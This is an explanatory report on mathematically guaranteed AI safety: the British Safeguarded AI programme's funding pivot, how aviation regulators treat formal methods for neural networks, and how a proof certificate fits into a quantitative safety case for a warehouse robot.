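AI has since become very good at the part both sides expected it to help with, as the proof about Signal's code shows. But in that work, specifications still took most of the researchers' effort, and their model of the world described a processor and attackers on a network, with no physical or social environment. Hatfield-Dodds had called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. The Signal proof is a strong demonstration for software, but nothing comparable appears to exist for an advanced AI system that acts in a complicated physical environment.

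### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, funded with £59 million from ARIA, set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks each output before it takes effect.

In November 2025, the programme cancelled the main phase of its machine-learning strand, which would have paid a team to develop AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that recent AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear without special funding, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth selecting. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million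 to software tools for modelling and proof.

The programme later dropped a planned funding call for applications in software-controlled physical systems. Under Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, it now prioritises cybersecurity. The original applications were meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to the programme, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

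According to the May 2026 thesis, international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited teams either to build and verify security-critical software or to attack it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

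The stated reasons do not include failure of the method. Cancelling the machine-learning strand fits the view that AI would soon be good at proofs. But the cancelled applications call would have tested guarantees about physical systems, which the critics doubt most. ARIA let its existing smaller projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and the new thesis still lists physical systems as a later goal.

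### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators are considering formal methods as one kind of evidence among several, and none appears to accept a proof certificate alone for a learned component.

Aviation engineers normally measure how much of a program's code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% on a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. High coverage is therefore almost no evidence that a network was tested adequately.

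In April 2023, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for learned components. They concluded that formal methods can help meet several certification objectives by showing that a network is stable, resists small disturbances and behaves as intended. They demonstrated the methods on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, for maintenance on the ground. They recommended no particular tool and said the methods need to scale better.

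Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as still "being explored" as a way to comply with EASA's requirements. EASA will initially not accept learned components at levels A and B, the two most critical assurance levels in aviation. During that period, a supplier could not get such a component approved even with a perfect proof about it.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has approved a method for showing that one neural network from Collins complies with FAA rules. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it partly because the pilot makes the decision, so a failure would do little harm. Collins began by submitting descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data, along with test results.

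The European rules are still developing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* reports that a joint European and American industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was also still in development in 2026.

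In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as American law bans selling drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, not proofs, so a law modelled on drug approval wouldn't necessarily require proof certificates.

### How a certificate fits into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to provide a safety case with quantitative guarantees, based on tests, theory or both. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Builders did this with approximate models and safety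 margins, without proofs about every part of a bridge.

In the robot's safety case, the certificate would support the claim that contact occurs in at most 0.12% of deliveries within the world model. If the owner accepts a total risk of 0.2%, the supplier also has to show that the world model fails in at most 0.08% of deliveries. The evidence for this would come from recordings, brake tests and expert review. Elsewhere in the case, the supplier would argue that the definition of contact covers the injuries that matter and that the robot runs the certified system.

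A regulator can confirm the certificate in seconds and spend the rest of the review on the evidence about the warehouse. The regulator also needs good reason to believe that the supplier's proof is about the system under review. Ammann lists this as a problem that needs further work, especially if the supplier wants to keep parts of the system secret.

A safety case also has to state what happens when new evidence contradicts it. If later recordings show that people run more often than the supplier claimed, the certificate is still valid for its world model, but the argument for using the robots no longer holds. The owner then has to stop the robots or slow them to a speed proven safe around people who run.
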